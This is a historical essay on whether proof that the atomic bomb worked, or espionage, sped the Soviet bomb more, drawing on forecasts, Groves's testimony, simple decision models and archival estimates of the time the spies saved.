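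The test took place on a dry plain about 170 kilometers west of Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. Builders had put up houses, a railway bridge and sections of tunnel around a metal tower, and set out 53 airplanes, 25 tanks and more than 1,500 animals to measure the bomb's effects. Beria arrived on 26 August. RDS-1 exploded at seven in the morning on 29 August, and he and Kurchatov reported to Stalin that its force was at least 10,000 tons of TNT.

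Beria embraced Kurchatov and told him it would have been a great misfortune if the bomb had not worked. Then he began to wonder whether it had. The physicist Mikhail Meshcheryakov was watching from an observation post. In 1946 the Americans had invited him to see their atomic tests at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, and Beria now asked him whether this explosion looked the same. According to Shamberg, Beria telephoned Stalin only after hearing that it did.

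Stalin did not announce the test. The world learned of it on 23 September, when President Truman said the United States had evidence of an atomic explosion in the Soviet Union.

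## 1945 to 1954: the argument that the bomb's existence was its largest secret

By the time Truman announced the Soviet test of August 1949, Americans had been arguing for four years about what the secret of the bomb was. Many scientists thought Hiroshima had revealed the most important part. Groves thought the secret was in the factories, and many politicians thought it consisted of documents the government could lock up. They also made very different guesses about when the Soviet Union would have a bomb, and the test showed how accurate those guesses were.

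### Wiener's version

The mathematician Norbert Wiener made the scientists' argument most clearly in *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy*, a chapter of the 1954 edition of his book *The Human Use of Human Beings*. Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things.

Wiener compared science to breaking a very hard code, because nobody arranged the laws of nature for human convenience. A government can guard its papers and its staff, but a foreign scientist can still study nature directly. Wiener concluded that a law of nature is about the worst thing a government can try to keep secret.

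Wiener argued that a codebreaker most needs to know that a message is not gibberish, which is why senders sometimes mix meaningless strings of letters into real messages. Physicists considering atomic explosives had the same difficulty, because the problem might have had no solution. He wrote that "the largest single item of information which we can make public" about such explosives is that they exist. A scientist who knows that a problem has an answer approaches it differently, he argued, and is already "some fifty per cent of his way toward that answer."

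Norbert Wiener thought the one atomic secret the United States might have kept was that a bomb could be built, and that it had revealed this to every potential enemy without hesitation. Once scientists knew a bomb was possible, he argued, talent and laboratories were widespread enough for others to repeat the work almost independently in "merely a few years anywhere in the world."

Wiener rejected the American belief in a national "know-how." Bohr was Danish, Fermi Italian and Leo Szilard, another physicist on the project, Hungarian, and it had taken the Nazi threat to bring such people together. But he granted that the United States was better than any other country at combining large numbers of scientists with large amounts of money. That was a big concession, because building a bomb required that combination.

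Wiener also thought secrecy slowed down the country that practiced it. During the war, an equation he had helped to solve came up in three unconnected military projects. Secrecy rules kept the projects apart, so the solution had, in effect, to be discovered three times before all of them could use it. He estimated the delay at six months to a year, and probably considerably more.

Wiener's "fifty per cent" is a figure of speech, and he does not explain what it is a percentage of. It makes more sense for a mathematician, who can stop looking for counterexamples once he knows a theorem is true, than for a project that consists mostly of building industrial plants. Wiener was writing after the Soviet test, so his "few years" was hindsight in the Soviet case. It was too short for France and China, which first tested bombs in 1960 and 1964.

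### "No essential secret"

Other scientists had made similar arguments before the Soviet test. After the war, Time quoted a statement by a group of American scientists, who said that trained staff could follow any of the routes in the Smyth Report and rediscover, step by step, what the Manhattan Project had found. They expected other countries to need two to five years.

Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, a physicist at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, set out the case in more detail in "How Close Is the Danger?", a chapter of *One World or None* by Compton, Bohr and colleagues (1946). The Federation of American Scientists published the paperback to explain the bomb to the public, and says it sold a hundred thousand copies at a dollar each (Federation of American Scientists, 2007).

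Gordin writes that Bethe and Seitz considered what it would take for the Soviet Union, France, China, Argentina, Sweden or Switzerland to make atomic weapons. They looked at each country's motives, scientists, technology, starting point and access to uranium, and estimated about five years, which meant 1951. Time's *World War III Preview*, a review of the book, summarized their view that nobody would need to steal secrets because "there is no essential secret."

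Wiener thought there had been one great secret and Bethe and Seitz thought there was none, but these views are compatible if the secret was that a bomb worked, which everyone knew by 1946. Bethe and Seitz were more careful than Wiener about what else a country needed. In their view, even a country with excellent physicists would not build a bomb if it lacked uranium or a reason to want one.

### Groves, Congress and the secret of the factories

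Groves gave the opposing view to the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945) on 28 and 29 November. He said the "real secret" was the preparation of the material, rather than the weapon design done at Los Alamos. If he had to repeat the project in another country, he would worry about the separation plants. His own people had been on the brink of failure with them, and over the edge "many times and for long periods of time."

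He had impressive evidence. At Hanford, DuPont had used more than 10,000 subcontractors, and he estimated that at least half of them needed special know-how. Some of that know-how had taken American industry more than 18 months to learn. He said the builders of a full-sized plant could learn about as much from a pilot plant as a reader could learn about a three-column story from its headline.

Groves estimated that another country making a serious effort could catch up on the basic science in about two years. Producing a bomb would take it 15 to 20 years if it worked in complete secrecy, or five to seven with a great deal of help from the United States, Britain and Switzerland. When the chairman, Senator Brien McMahon, asked whether this was a guess, Groves agreed that it was and added that the true figure might be 40 or 50 years.

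But he also conceded a small point to the scientists. When asked what had gone into the bomb besides science and engineering, he mentioned the decisions about which route to take, and said these were probably less important now "because people know that we were successful."

Groves also told the senators how long he thought the Americans would need if they had to start again. Working from memory, without their notebooks, they would need two years. With the notebooks, the work would be much easier but would still take almost two years. The original crash program had taken at least three. So in his opinion, experience would save the Americans about a year, and the written record would save them little more. A foreign country would have neither the experience nor American industry, so the figures don't apply to one directly, but they fit poorly with a policy of guarding documents.

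Groves was badly wrong about what other countries were doing. He told the committee that, as far as he knew, none of them was making a determined effort yet, and that they were still discussing methods and working in laboratories. But Stalin had created the Special Committee three months earlier.

Several senators wanted to hear that the American lead would last. Bourke Hickenlooper asked whether vigorous research could keep the country several steps ahead, and Groves said it could do so "for all time to come" if both sides followed the same rules on secrecy. Eugene Millikin got him to agree that thousands of the parts depended on skills that American firms and craftsmen had built over generations. McMahon pointed out that a rival could be dangerous without overtaking the United States, and Groves agreed. Other witnesses disagreed with Groves more openly. Time reported that Irving Langmuir,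 a Nobel Prize-winning chemist at General Electric, told the committee that secrecy would not save the country.

*Loose Talk* (Shapin, 2021), a review of Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy, describes how politicians settled the matter. Some had started close to Groves's position. In September 1945 Truman told his secretary of state that there was no "precious secret" to steal, and in November Churchill said that the Americans should protect their production methods. But many members of Congress believed that another country could build a bomb only if American data leaked, and that vigilance could prevent this. Although scientists told them otherwise, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created a category called "restricted data." It covered all data on making or using atomic weapons and on producing their material, whoever had discovered it. Anyone who passed on such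 data in order to injure the United States could face life imprisonment or death.

Congress was protecting the method of building a bomb, which made some sense, but it could not take back Hiroshima's proof that a bomb works. The British arrested Klaus Fuchs in 1950, and American officials took his case as evidence that secret knowledge had mattered most. Shapin notes that Fuchs seems to have known little about plutonium production. Fuchs had given Moscow a great deal of design information, but Groves had never considered the design the hardest part of building a bomb.

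### The forecasts

The forecasts are the closest thing we have to a test of these beliefs. Most of the dates below come from Gordin. The CIA and British dates come from *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005), an article by a CIA historian. The last column compares each forecast with the Soviet test of August 1949.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Expected first bomb | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
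| Leo Szilard | October 1945 | About 1951 | 2 years late |
| Leslie Groves | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965, if built in secret | 11 to 16 years late |
| Senator Arthur Vandenberg | December 1945 | Perhaps late 1947 | Nearly 2 years early |
| Bethe and Seitz | 1946 | About 1951 | About 2 years late |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | May 1948 | 1952 at the earliest | Nearly 3 years late, or more |
| CIA | July 1948 | Most probably mid-1953 | Nearly 4 years late |
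| British Joint Intelligence Committee | July 1948 | By January 1951 | Up to 16 months late |

Some of these people were less certain than the table suggests. Groves had told the War Department in September 1945 that the Soviet Union might need up to ten years, and in October he told the House of Representatives that it might need anywhere from five to twenty. Within six months, Vandenberg changed his estimate from two years to no more than five. Compton, who had directed the Chicago laboratory where the Franck committee worked, added that he would not be surprised if the Soviet Union still had no bomb in 1970. Oppenheimer wrote in April 1948 that it would not have one "for a long time to come." At his 1954 security clearance hearing, he admitted that this had been a bad guess.

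Gordin notices that people with more secret information tended to predict a longer wait for a Soviet bomb, and that the shorter estimates were more accurate. Groves knew, as few outsiders did, that he had bought up nearly all the known uranium. When a senator asked him about raw materials, he declined to answer in public, so his listeners could not weigh one of his best reasons for expecting a long delay. He also knew how hard the plants had been to build. Industrial construction was his specialty, and he probably gave its difficulty too much weight.

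But Gordin doubts that the physicists deserve much credit. Groves had correctly foreseen what would slow the Soviet project most, but he had not accounted for Stalin. He told the senators that forced labor was useless except for simple physical work like shoveling dirt, because one unwilling man could ruin a technical process by turning a valve. He was probably right about technical work, but Stalin used his prisoners largely for digging and construction.

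The accuracy of the physicists' forecast was therefore partly luck. They underestimated both the obstacles and how brutally Stalin would remove them, and the two errors partly canceled out. They also did not allow for spies. If espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years, as historians often estimate, 1951 may have been about right for a Soviet program without it.

Gordin also warns that the forecasters often did not define what they were forecasting. "Having the bomb" could mean understanding the physics, running a reactor, testing a weapon or possessing a stockpile. This made it easy for people to agree on "five years" for different reasons, and for those who said it in 1945 to keep saying it in 1947 and 1949. In September 1948 the CIA gave mid-1950 as the earliest date, about five years after Hiroshima, and mid-1953 as the probable date, about five years after the forecast.

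Steury shows that the CIA became less accurate as it did more analysis. In October 1946 its analysts expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they had settled on mid-1953 as the most likely date, and they reissued that estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the test. He criticizes them for basing their schedule on American experience and ignoring the "incalculable advantage" the Soviets had in knowing for certain that a bomb could work.

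The American schedule was a better guide than Steury allows. In June 1947 the analysts assumed that the Soviet Union had at most just reached the stage of Fermi's first reactor, and calculated that it could not have a bomb before January 1950. That matches the 957 days the Americans took to get from their first reactor to their first test. But the analysts had the wrong starting date. Kurchatov had started the F-1 reactor on 25 December 1946, and 957 days from then is 8 August 1949, three weeks before the Soviet test.

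The analysts' larger mistake was about uranium. They relied on prewar geological surveys, which suggested that the Soviet Union had very little. An informant at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when total American production of such calcium was only three to five tons a year. Chemists could use the calcium to make uranium metal. The analysts calculated that the shipments were enough for as much as 60 tons of uranium a month, but they decided to trust the surveys instead.

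The forecasts are evidence against Groves's belief that his factories would protect the American monopoly for 15 or 20 years, but they do not show that Wiener was right about why the monopoly ended so soon. The Soviet Union had spies, the Smyth Report, Stalin's backing and proof that a bomb could work all at the same time, and we cannot separate their effects using the date of one test.

### When a bomb is worth paying for

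The argument becomes clearer as a rule for spending money. Suppose a government must decide whether to start a full program that will cost C, whether or not it succeeds. A bomb would be worth V to it, and it believes there is a probability p that a bomb will work. It should start the program if

pV > C

Wiener's argument is about p, the probability a country assigns to the bomb working. Proof raises p to 1. Groves's argument is mainly about C, the cost of building the bomb, since a country without American know-how would have to spend far more. A stolen design reduces C because the thief can skip some of the work.

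In this example, a bomb is worth 10, a program costs 2, and a stolen design cuts that cost to 1.5, all in arbitrary units. The table compares a government that thinks a bomb has a 10% chance of working with one that thinks the chance is 18%.

| Starting belief | What the government obtains | pV | C | Full program? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Nothing | 1.0 | 2.0 | No |
| 0.10 | Stolen design | 1.0 | 1.5 | No |
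| 0.10 | Proof, so p becomes 1 | 10.0 | 2.0 | Yes |
| 0.18 | Nothing | 1.8 | 2.0 | No |
| 0.18 | Stolen design | 1.8 | 1.5 | Yes |

The more doubtful government does not start a program even when a stolen design cuts the cost by a quarter. Spies would have to cut the cost by more than half to persuade it, but proof that a bomb works is enough by itself. The slightly less doubtful government needs only the stolen design.

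The government starts the program only if p is above C divided by V, which is 0.20 without a stolen design and 0.15 with one. The design therefore changes the decision only when p is between 0.15 and 0.20. Below 0.15, the government won't start unless something raises its estimate of p. Above 0.20, it would have started anyway, although the stolen design still saves money and probably time.

With the same numbers, a doubtful government might still pay for a laboratory that could settle for certain whether a bomb would work. At p = 0.10, there is a one-in-ten chance that the answer is yes, in which case the government goes ahead and gains 10 − 2 = 8. It should therefore pay up to 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 for the answer. Stalin did something similar in 1942, when he refused to fund a bomb program but was willing to pay to find out whether a bomb was possible. When the Americans bombed Hiroshima, he learned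 for free that it was.

In practice, one event can change all three quantities. Stolen papers can raise p as well as cut C, if the reader trusts them. They convinced Kurchatov, but Beria suspected a trap, and the p that matters is that of whoever controls the money. Hiroshima may also have raised V by making Stalin more afraid of American pressure. At p = 0.18, a rise in V from 10 to just over 11 is enough to start the program even if p doesn't change, but at p = 0.10, V has to double. So fear alone could have persuaded a leader who was already close to starting the program, but a real skeptic would have needed proof or a much larger increase in fear.

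Nobody knows what numbers Stalin would have given. In the model, proof that a bomb works can matter more than a stolen design, but whether it did in 1945 depends on how much he had doubted that one would.

### Learning from failure

So far p has stayed fixed until proof arrives, but a government also learns from its own attempts. If its scientists work for years without success, the problem is more likely to be impossible, so p should fall.

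Suppose a government starts with p = 0.5. If a bomb is possible, its scientists succeed at a steady rate of 0.25 a year, meaning that the average wait for success is four years. Economists call this the hazard rate. The chance that they would still have nothing after four years is then e⁻¹, or about 0.37. If a bomb is impossible, the chance that they would have nothing is 1. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the new value of p:

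p = (0.5 × 0.37) / (0.5 × 0.37 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.27

Four years of failure have cut the government's confidence almost in half. (If it has a flat 25% chance at the end of each year, p falls to 0.24.) After about five and a half years, p falls below 0.20, and the government in the earlier example would no longer start a full program. If it can also see an equally capable rival failing, p falls to about 0.12 after four years.

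Once the rival succeeds, p, the probability that a bomb is possible, rises to 1 and stays there, because Bayes' rule cannot reduce a certainty. When a plant breaks down, its managers can then conclude that they have made a mistake, rather than wonder whether a bomb is impossible. This is a more exact version of Wiener's remark that a scientist's attitude changes once he knows there is an answer. But the rival's success doesn't make it certain that any particular enrichment method will work.

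Economists have studied the same effect in commercial research. Choi (1991), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, modeled firms that race to invent something without knowing how hard it is. When one firm completes an intermediate stage, its rival falls further behind and is less likely to win, but it also learns that the project may be easier than it feared. Choi sums up the reaction to this second effect as "If you can do that, why not me?" The rival's response depends on which effect is stronger. Hussain, in *A R&D Race with Dual Uncertainties*, explains that in earlier models a firm that fell behind would slow down or drop out, whereas in Choi's model it can speed up.

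Choi's encouraging effect should be even stronger for weapons than for patents. A firm that makes an invention second may find that the first firm owns it, but the second country to build an atomic bomb still gets the bomb, and may want it more because its rival has one. Choi also suggests that his model could explain why firms sometimes shelve their innovations. The Franck committee had considered a similar policy for the bomb.

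Other models describe the period before anyone succeeds. In *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning* (Malueg and Tsutsui, 1997), firms that do not know how easy an innovation is become pessimistic, cut their spending and may leave the race. Hussain finds that a firm's effort equals the effort it would make if it were certain, multiplied by p, the probability it currently assigns to the innovation being possible. At p = 0.27, it would make about a quarter of the full effort. Scaling effort to belief fits the wartime Soviet Union better than an all-or-nothing decision does, because Stalin kept a small project going for years.

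It is less clear that failure had made Soviet leaders doubtful. Kurchatov's laboratory had never had the people or the uranium for a serious attempt, so its lack of a bomb was weak evidence that a bomb was impossible. Still, if Stalin meant what he told Harriman about failed Soviet and German attempts, he had taken those failures as evidence that a bomb was impossible.

Hussain's main example is the 1989 announcement by the chemists Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann that they had produced energy by nuclear fusion at room temperature. They had not repeated their experiment, because they feared that a rival team would announce first. Many laboratories rushed to reproduce the result, but most failed, and research fell back to a low level. The announcement raised everyone's p for a while and the failures lowered it again, which could not have happened after Hiroshima.

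### Where proof makes no difference

A government that already believes a bomb will work learns little from seeing one explode. The Americans started their crash program in 1942 based only on calculations. In the example, any government with p above 0.20 would have started already, and raising p to 1 would not change its decision. If Stalin had already been as confident as Kurchatov, proof that the bomb worked could not explain his decision of August 1945.

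Proof that a bomb works also will not persuade a government to build one if it does not want one enough. Argentina, Sweden and Switzerland were on Bethe and Seitz's list, and all three knew after Hiroshima that a bomb worked, but none ever built one. Bethe and Seitz were estimating what countries could do, which is a poor guide to what they will do. High cost can also rule out a program. If a bomb is worth 10 to a small country but costs 12, the country should not start even when p is 1.

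Finally, proof that a bomb works cannot replace missing materials. A country that can get no uranium cannot build a bomb, no matter what its leaders believe or how much they spend. In the Soviet case, proof could speed up the search for ore, but Kurchatov still had to wait for the ore itself.

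## After the archives opened: the time saved by espionage and by proof

In 1992 the Russian Foreign Intelligence Service released a collection of its wartime documents on the atomic bomb, which a Russian history of science journal printed. *Soviet Atomic Espionage During World War II* (Nuclear Weapon Archive, 1998) describes their detail as extraordinary. Khariton admitted the same year that RDS-1 had been a copy. Soviet authorities had always insisted that their scientists did the work without stolen information. After 1992 nobody could maintain that, and the debate turned to how much the spies had contributed. Judging whether proof saved more time than espionage requires knowing how much time espionage saved.

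### Estimates of the saving

The earliest official American figure comes from the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a study that the committee's staff finished within weeks of the conviction of Julius and Ethel Rosenberg. The staff concluded that four people had advanced the Soviet program by "18 months as a minimum":

- Klaus Fuchs
- Allan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked in Canada
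- David Greenglass, an army machinist at Los Alamos
- Bruno Pontecorvo, an Italian-born physicist who had disappeared behind the Iron Curtain in 1950

The staff had no evidence that Pontecorvo had ever spied. They included him because Moscow could now simply ask him what he knew.

The staff mainly argued that espionage had helped the Soviet Union avoid false leads. The Americans had built three kinds of uranium enrichment plant, and gaseous diffusion had turned out to be far better than the other two. Fuchs had worked on gaseous diffusion, so he could help the Soviet Union avoid the Americans' mistakes. The staff wrote that if the United States had known early in the war what Moscow knew by the end of 1945, the American project would be at least 18 months further ahead. They conceded that the Soviet Union could have broken the monopoly unaided.

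This was an informed guess, made without any Soviet evidence. The first Soviet bomb used plutonium, so the gaseous diffusion plant contributed nothing to it, and the staff could only speculate about what May and Pontecorvo had revealed about plutonium reactors. The committee was also not a neutral judge of what secrets were worth, since it considered guarding them part of its job. Still, its figure is close to the year or so that Groves thought the Americans would save if they had to repeat the project.

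Holloway had much better evidence, including interviews with the Soviet designers. According to Carnegie Quarterly's summary, *Stalin and the Bomb* gives 1951 or 1952 as the best estimate of when the Soviet Union could have built a bomb without intelligence. The actual test was in August 1949, so by that estimate espionage saved between 16 and 40 months. Holloway's main reason was that Soviet physicists had already made much progress by 1941, which also helped them use what the spies sent so well. He finished the book before Russia published most of its documents, but he told the Atomic Heritage Foundation in 2018 that the documents would not change the fundamental story.

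The Russians who had taken part argued about who deserved credit rather than how many months espionage had saved. Khariton and Smirnov (1993), in *The Khariton version*, rejected the idea that intelligence officers, not physicists, had produced the first Soviet bomb. They based their case on Soviet research before 1941, according to *Soviet scientists speak out* (1993), a summary of their lecture at the Kurchatov Institute. Khariton was defending his life's work, but he had also admitted to copying the American design.

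Intelligence veterans had the opposite interest. One of them, Colonel Vladimir Barkovsky, supplied unpublished material for *Dividing the glory of the fathers* (1993), which did not take sides. But Vyacheslav Trubnikov, the first deputy head of the Foreign Intelligence Service, insisted that the physicists had done most of the work. In The Moscow Times' *Ex KGB*, he said that nobody could look at an atomic bomb and copy it "just like that." This is fairly good evidence because he was giving his own service less credit, although he was also denying a report that a leading Western scientist had passed secrets to Moscow.

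Chernyshev (2025), in *Role of Academy of Sciences in Atomic Project*, considers intelligence most important from 1941 to 1945 and the Soviet Union's own efforts decisive from 1946 to 1949. He works at the weapons laboratory that Khariton led. His division is reasonable, but we can't tell from it how many months the spies saved.

The American historian John Earl Haynes gives espionage the most credit. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *John Earl Haynes’s Interview* (2017), he said that it made the Soviet bomb "much faster and much cheaper." He said Soviet physicists already knew the theory, and the spies told them which engineering methods worked. He also claimed, wrongly, that the Soviet project needed only a fraction of the time and manpower of the American one. The Soviet project grew larger than the American one and took just as long to get from a first reactor to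 a first test. It may still have needed far more time and manpower without espionage, but Haynes did not estimate how much more.

Saving even one year would have mattered. Haynes pointed out that Stalin listed the Soviet bomb among three reasons for letting North Korea invade the South in 1950, and the invasion came ten months after the test.

### Koval and Seborer

The committee's staff left out the spy Ted Hall and had never heard of two others, George Koval and Oscar Seborer.

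Koval was born in the United States, moved to the Soviet Union with his communist parents and took an engineering degree in Moscow. Soviet military intelligence, the GRU, recruited him and sent him back to America. The US Army then drafted him and trained him further. By luck for the GRU, it assigned him to radiation safety at Oak Ridge and later at a plant in Ohio. The FBI did not realize he was a spy until years after he returned to Moscow. His posts gave him access to the production side of the project, where Moscow had fewer sources than on weapon design. But Haynes warned that historians know almost nothing about GRU operations, so nobody can say how much time Koval's reports saved.

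Seborer was an army technician who worked at Los Alamos from 1944 to 1946. *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (Klehr and Haynes, 2019) identified him from FBI files as the fourth Soviet spy there. In 1955 Isidore Needleman, a lawyer with links to Soviet intelligence, wrote on a piece of paper that Seborer had "handed over to them the formula for the 'A' bomb." He showed the paper to a friend, not knowing that the friend was an FBI informant, and then burned it.

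The New York Times reported that Seborer had probably known more than the other three spies at Los Alamos. Alan Carr, the laboratory's historian, checked its classified records and disagreed. In *The Story of Oscar Seborer, Atomic Spy*, Carr (2020) wrote that Seborer worked on the circuits that fired the bomb's detonators and probably knew them well, but had only a limited view of the whole project. Fuchs had helped develop the implosion bomb and knew as much about it as anyone.

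Mark Kramer, a Cold War historian at Harvard, said in The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* that espionage had helped Soviet scientists much more than they were willing to admit, by keeping them away from false leads.

These discoveries should not add much to the estimates. Holloway's date is for a Soviet Union with no intelligence, so it already allows for whatever Koval and Seborer sent. The American figure could rise, because the committee's staff based it on what particular spies had known. But a fourth source inside Los Alamos mostly repeated what the other three had sent. The repetition gave Moscow more confidence in the information, since it could compare a senior physicist's report with those of a junior physicist and a machinist.

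### What the bombs of 1951 show

The Soviet Union tested two bombs of its own design in the autumn of 1951. RDS-2, tested on 24 September, used plutonium. RDS-3, dropped from an aircraft on 18 October, used both plutonium and enriched uranium. About two years after testing RDS-1, a copy of the American bomb, Khariton's designers had improved on it with bombs that were much lighter and nearly twice as powerful.

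They had some help with this. In September 1945 Fuchs had also reported on advanced ideas for better bombs, according to *The Soviet Program Takes Root*, and the designers had learned a lot by building RDS-1. But they had spent their first years on the copy, and without a stolen plan they would have started on their own design earlier. Since the help sped up their own design and the copying delayed it, 1951 remains a sensible guess for when they could have had a bomb without the American plan.

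Better designers could not have brought the first test forward, however, because the Soviet Union also needed plutonium:

test date = the later of (design ready, plutonium ready)

The designers had solved their problems by January 1949, but the plutonium parts were not ready until August. Any design time that Fuchs and Hall saved therefore brought the test forward only by the amount beyond seven months. The table shows the effect of slower design work if everything else had stayed the same.

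| Extra design time without the stolen plan | Design ready | First test | Time the plan saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | July 1949 | August 1949 | None |
| 12 months | January 1950 | January 1950 | 5 months |
| 24 months | January 1951 | January 1951 | 17 months |
| 36 months | January 1952 | January 1952 | 29 months |

The stolen plan alone could have saved the committee's 18 months only if the designers would have needed about 25 more months without it, which is believable. For the plan to have saved 40 months, the top of Holloway's range, they would have needed almost four more years without it. That is hard to believe of people who tested RDS-2 in 1951.

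Espionage could have saved more time than this if it also helped the Soviets get plutonium sooner. Kurchatov's first reactor apparently followed the design of a test reactor at Hanford, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive. But he could not have started it much earlier, whatever the design, because he had to wait for the uranium metal. The effect on the large production reactor is harder to judge, since nobody knows how many more mistakes its engineers would have made without American information. The best estimate of the total time saved is still one to two years.

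### Three alternative histories

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, with help from both espionage and the proof that a bomb could work. The time each saved is how much later the bomb would have come without it but with the other. So the strong claim is true only if the Soviet Union would have finished later with spies alone than with proof alone.

**Hiroshima without spies.** Without espionage, the Soviet Union would have tested its first bomb in roughly 1951 or 1952. Holloway's estimate, the Soviet bombs of 1951 and some of the old forecasts support this date. The forecasters did not know about the spies, so they were in effect predicting a Soviet program without them. Bethe and Seitz, for example, had predicted 1951. The later date in the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* counts for less, because the CIA misjudged how far the Soviet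 project had got.

The hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic explosion to set off nuclear fusion, is a real example of proof without stolen plans. Soviet leaders did not learn much from the first large American test, in November 1952, because they could not tell how powerful it had been. In the spring of 1954 the Americans tested again in the Pacific. Soviet aircraft collected the radioactive dust, which showed Soviet scientists that the explosion had been thermonuclear. Holloway says that the scientists did not work out the design from the dust. They found it themselves and tested it in November 1955, about a year and a half after the American tests in the Pacific.

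Just before that test, Kurchatov, Khariton and others wrote to the Soviet leadership that they did not know whether the Americans had had the same idea, but that the power of the American explosions suggested they had. Holloway takes this as evidence that the Soviet designers had not stolen the idea. This shows how quickly good designers can catch up once they know that something works, but in 1954 the Soviet designers already had the factories, materials and government trust that they had lacked in 1945.

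If the Americans had tested their bomb in the New Mexico desert in July 1945 and then kept it secret instead of bombing Hiroshima, Stalin would still have had proof from his spies within about two months that it worked. Beria knew beforehand that a test was coming. Fuchs met his courier in September and told him how fast the Americans were producing uranium-235 and plutonium, and in October Beria received a detailed plan of the plutonium bomb. The same people would have reported that the test had succeeded.

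He might not have trusted the news, because Beria had suspected a trap before and a secret report of an explosion in a desert is easier to doubt than a destroyed city. But the reports would have come from several people who had helped build the bomb, and Soviet intelligence could have looked for other signs, such as the continued expansion of the American plants.

Nobody can say when the Soviet Union would have built a bomb with espionage but no proof that one could work. Stalin would have had no proof at all only if the American bomb had failed or never been finished. His spies would then have had no working design to steal, so taking away the proof also makes the espionage less valuable. The nearest thing to evidence is the period from 1941 to 1945, when Moscow had excellent intelligence and no proof. The Soviet project stayed small in those years, but the country was also fighting Germany.

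With neither espionage nor the proof of Hiroshima, the Soviet Union would still have had the ideas it needed. Time's *Russian Manhattan Project* reports a RAND study of Soviet papers, which found that Soviet nuclear physics in 1939 and 1940 was as advanced as any country's. Leningrad had continental Europe's first cyclotron, a machine for accelerating particles, and before the war Soviet physicists were planning another three times as powerful as the big one at Berkeley.

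The Soviet Union was short of physicists. Chernyshev counts just over 340 in the country's main physics institutes at the end of 1945, of whom about 140 worked on nuclear problems. Without Hiroshima, they would have had to persuade Stalin to spend a fortune in a ruined country on something no one had done. They might have managed it in a few years if he had become frightened enough, as the Americans had been in 1942, or they might have spent a decade on research reactors, so any date for a Soviet bomb would be a guess.

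### Fear of American power

Perhaps Stalin hurried because the Americans had a terrible weapon, not because he had learned that such a weapon was possible. His decision on the hydrogen bomb is good evidence for this. In the summer of 1949 Soviet physicists told Beria that they could probably build a hydrogen bomb and recommended going ahead. He did nothing, because he was preoccupied with the first atomic test. At the end of January 1950 Truman announced that the United States would develop one. Beria at once asked for draft decrees, and Stalin signed them before the end of February. Beria told him that the weapon would be difficult and expensive to build, but that the Soviet Union needed it because the enemy was going to have it.

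Nobody had proved by February 1950 that a hydrogen bomb would work. Stalin acted on America's intention to build one, which shows that fear of falling behind could motivate him even without proof.

Stalin had more use for proof in 1945 than in 1950. By 1950 Kurchatov's scientists had just built an atomic bomb, so he had reason to believe them when they said that a hydrogen bomb was probably possible. Before Hiroshima they had built nothing, and Stalin had little confidence in the project. He told Harriman that they had tried and failed. Truman's hydrogen bomb announcement also concerned a weapon the Americans had not yet built, whereas Stalin learned of the atomic threat and saw proof that the bomb worked on the same day. Even so, the hydrogen bomb decision should make us less confident that proof was essential.

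Chernyshev thinks that an earlier decision to speed up the project would hardly have produced an earlier bomb, because the Soviet Union had no uranium. This is convincing for most of the war, when Germany occupied the places where the Red Army later found its ore. But a later decision could still have delayed the bomb, because the large search for uranium in Eastern Europe was itself part of the crash program. If Stalin had waited until 1947 to give the order, much of the ore would probably have come later too.

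### The Smyth Report and the other states

Even without spies, the Soviet Union would have had the Smyth Report, which described the methods that had worked. The Russian edition had a print run of 30,000 copies, according to Chernyshev, and cost five rubles. Imagining the Soviet program without espionage therefore does not isolate the effect of Hiroshima's proof that a bomb works. Some of the speed that people attribute to that proof came from a report that the US government could have kept secret.

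The same book makes espionage look less important. Haynes, Kramer and the committee's staff all emphasize that spies steered Soviet scientists away from false leads, but after August 1945 a reader in Moscow could learn much of that from Smyth. The stolen papers were still far better on engineering details and on the design of the plutonium bomb, which Smyth had left out. Even with both sources, the Soviet Union paid to pursue several routes at once.

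Other capable countries had the same proof and the same book, and they did not hurry. Britain, the most striking case, did not test a bomb until October 1952, three years after the Soviet Union. Its scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and after the war Fuchs ran the theoretical physics division of its main atomic laboratory, so the British could get openly from him what Moscow had to get through couriers.

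So proof did not generally make governments hurry. This is compatible with the weak claim, which is only about the Soviet Union. But it suggests that Stalin's fear and his power to take whatever he wanted from the rest of the economy mattered as much as anything he learned in August 1945.

### When proof made the stolen papers useful

Espionage and proof also made each other more valuable. When the full plan of the plutonium bomb arrived in October 1945, Beria had less reason to fear a trap, because he knew that the Americans had already built an atomic bomb and destroyed a city with it. Khariton still had to check that the plan was genuine.

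The first Soviet work on the hydrogen bomb shows that stolen plans can be of little use when no one has proved that the design works. In 1948 Fuchs gave Moscow an account of the American design of 1946. Beria's project then set up two groups. Zeldovich's group received the stolen information, but the group under the physicist Igor Tamm, which included Andrei Sakharov, did not. Neither country ever made the 1946 design work. Sakharov thought of a different one, with alternating layers of fusion fuel and heavy metal, and the Soviet Union tested it successfully in August 1953. Fuchs had reported the American designs for both the atomic bomb and the hydrogen bomb accurately, but the Americans had made only the atomic bomb work.

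Because of this, one cannot divide the four years between Hiroshima and the Soviet test into a share for the spies and a share for the proof. The spies' papers would have been less valuable without the proof that a bomb works, and designers who had only that proof would still have faced years of work.

### Verdict

The weak claim is that proof a bomb could work led the Soviet Union to build one at full speed, and it is probably true. Stalin had kept his project small for years, then made it the country's first priority two weeks after Hiroshima. Fear of American pressure and the end of the war were certainly part of the reason. But he had been told repeatedly that a bomb was very difficult to build, and he probably would not have committed so much of a ruined economy to one in August 1945 if he had still thought it might fail.

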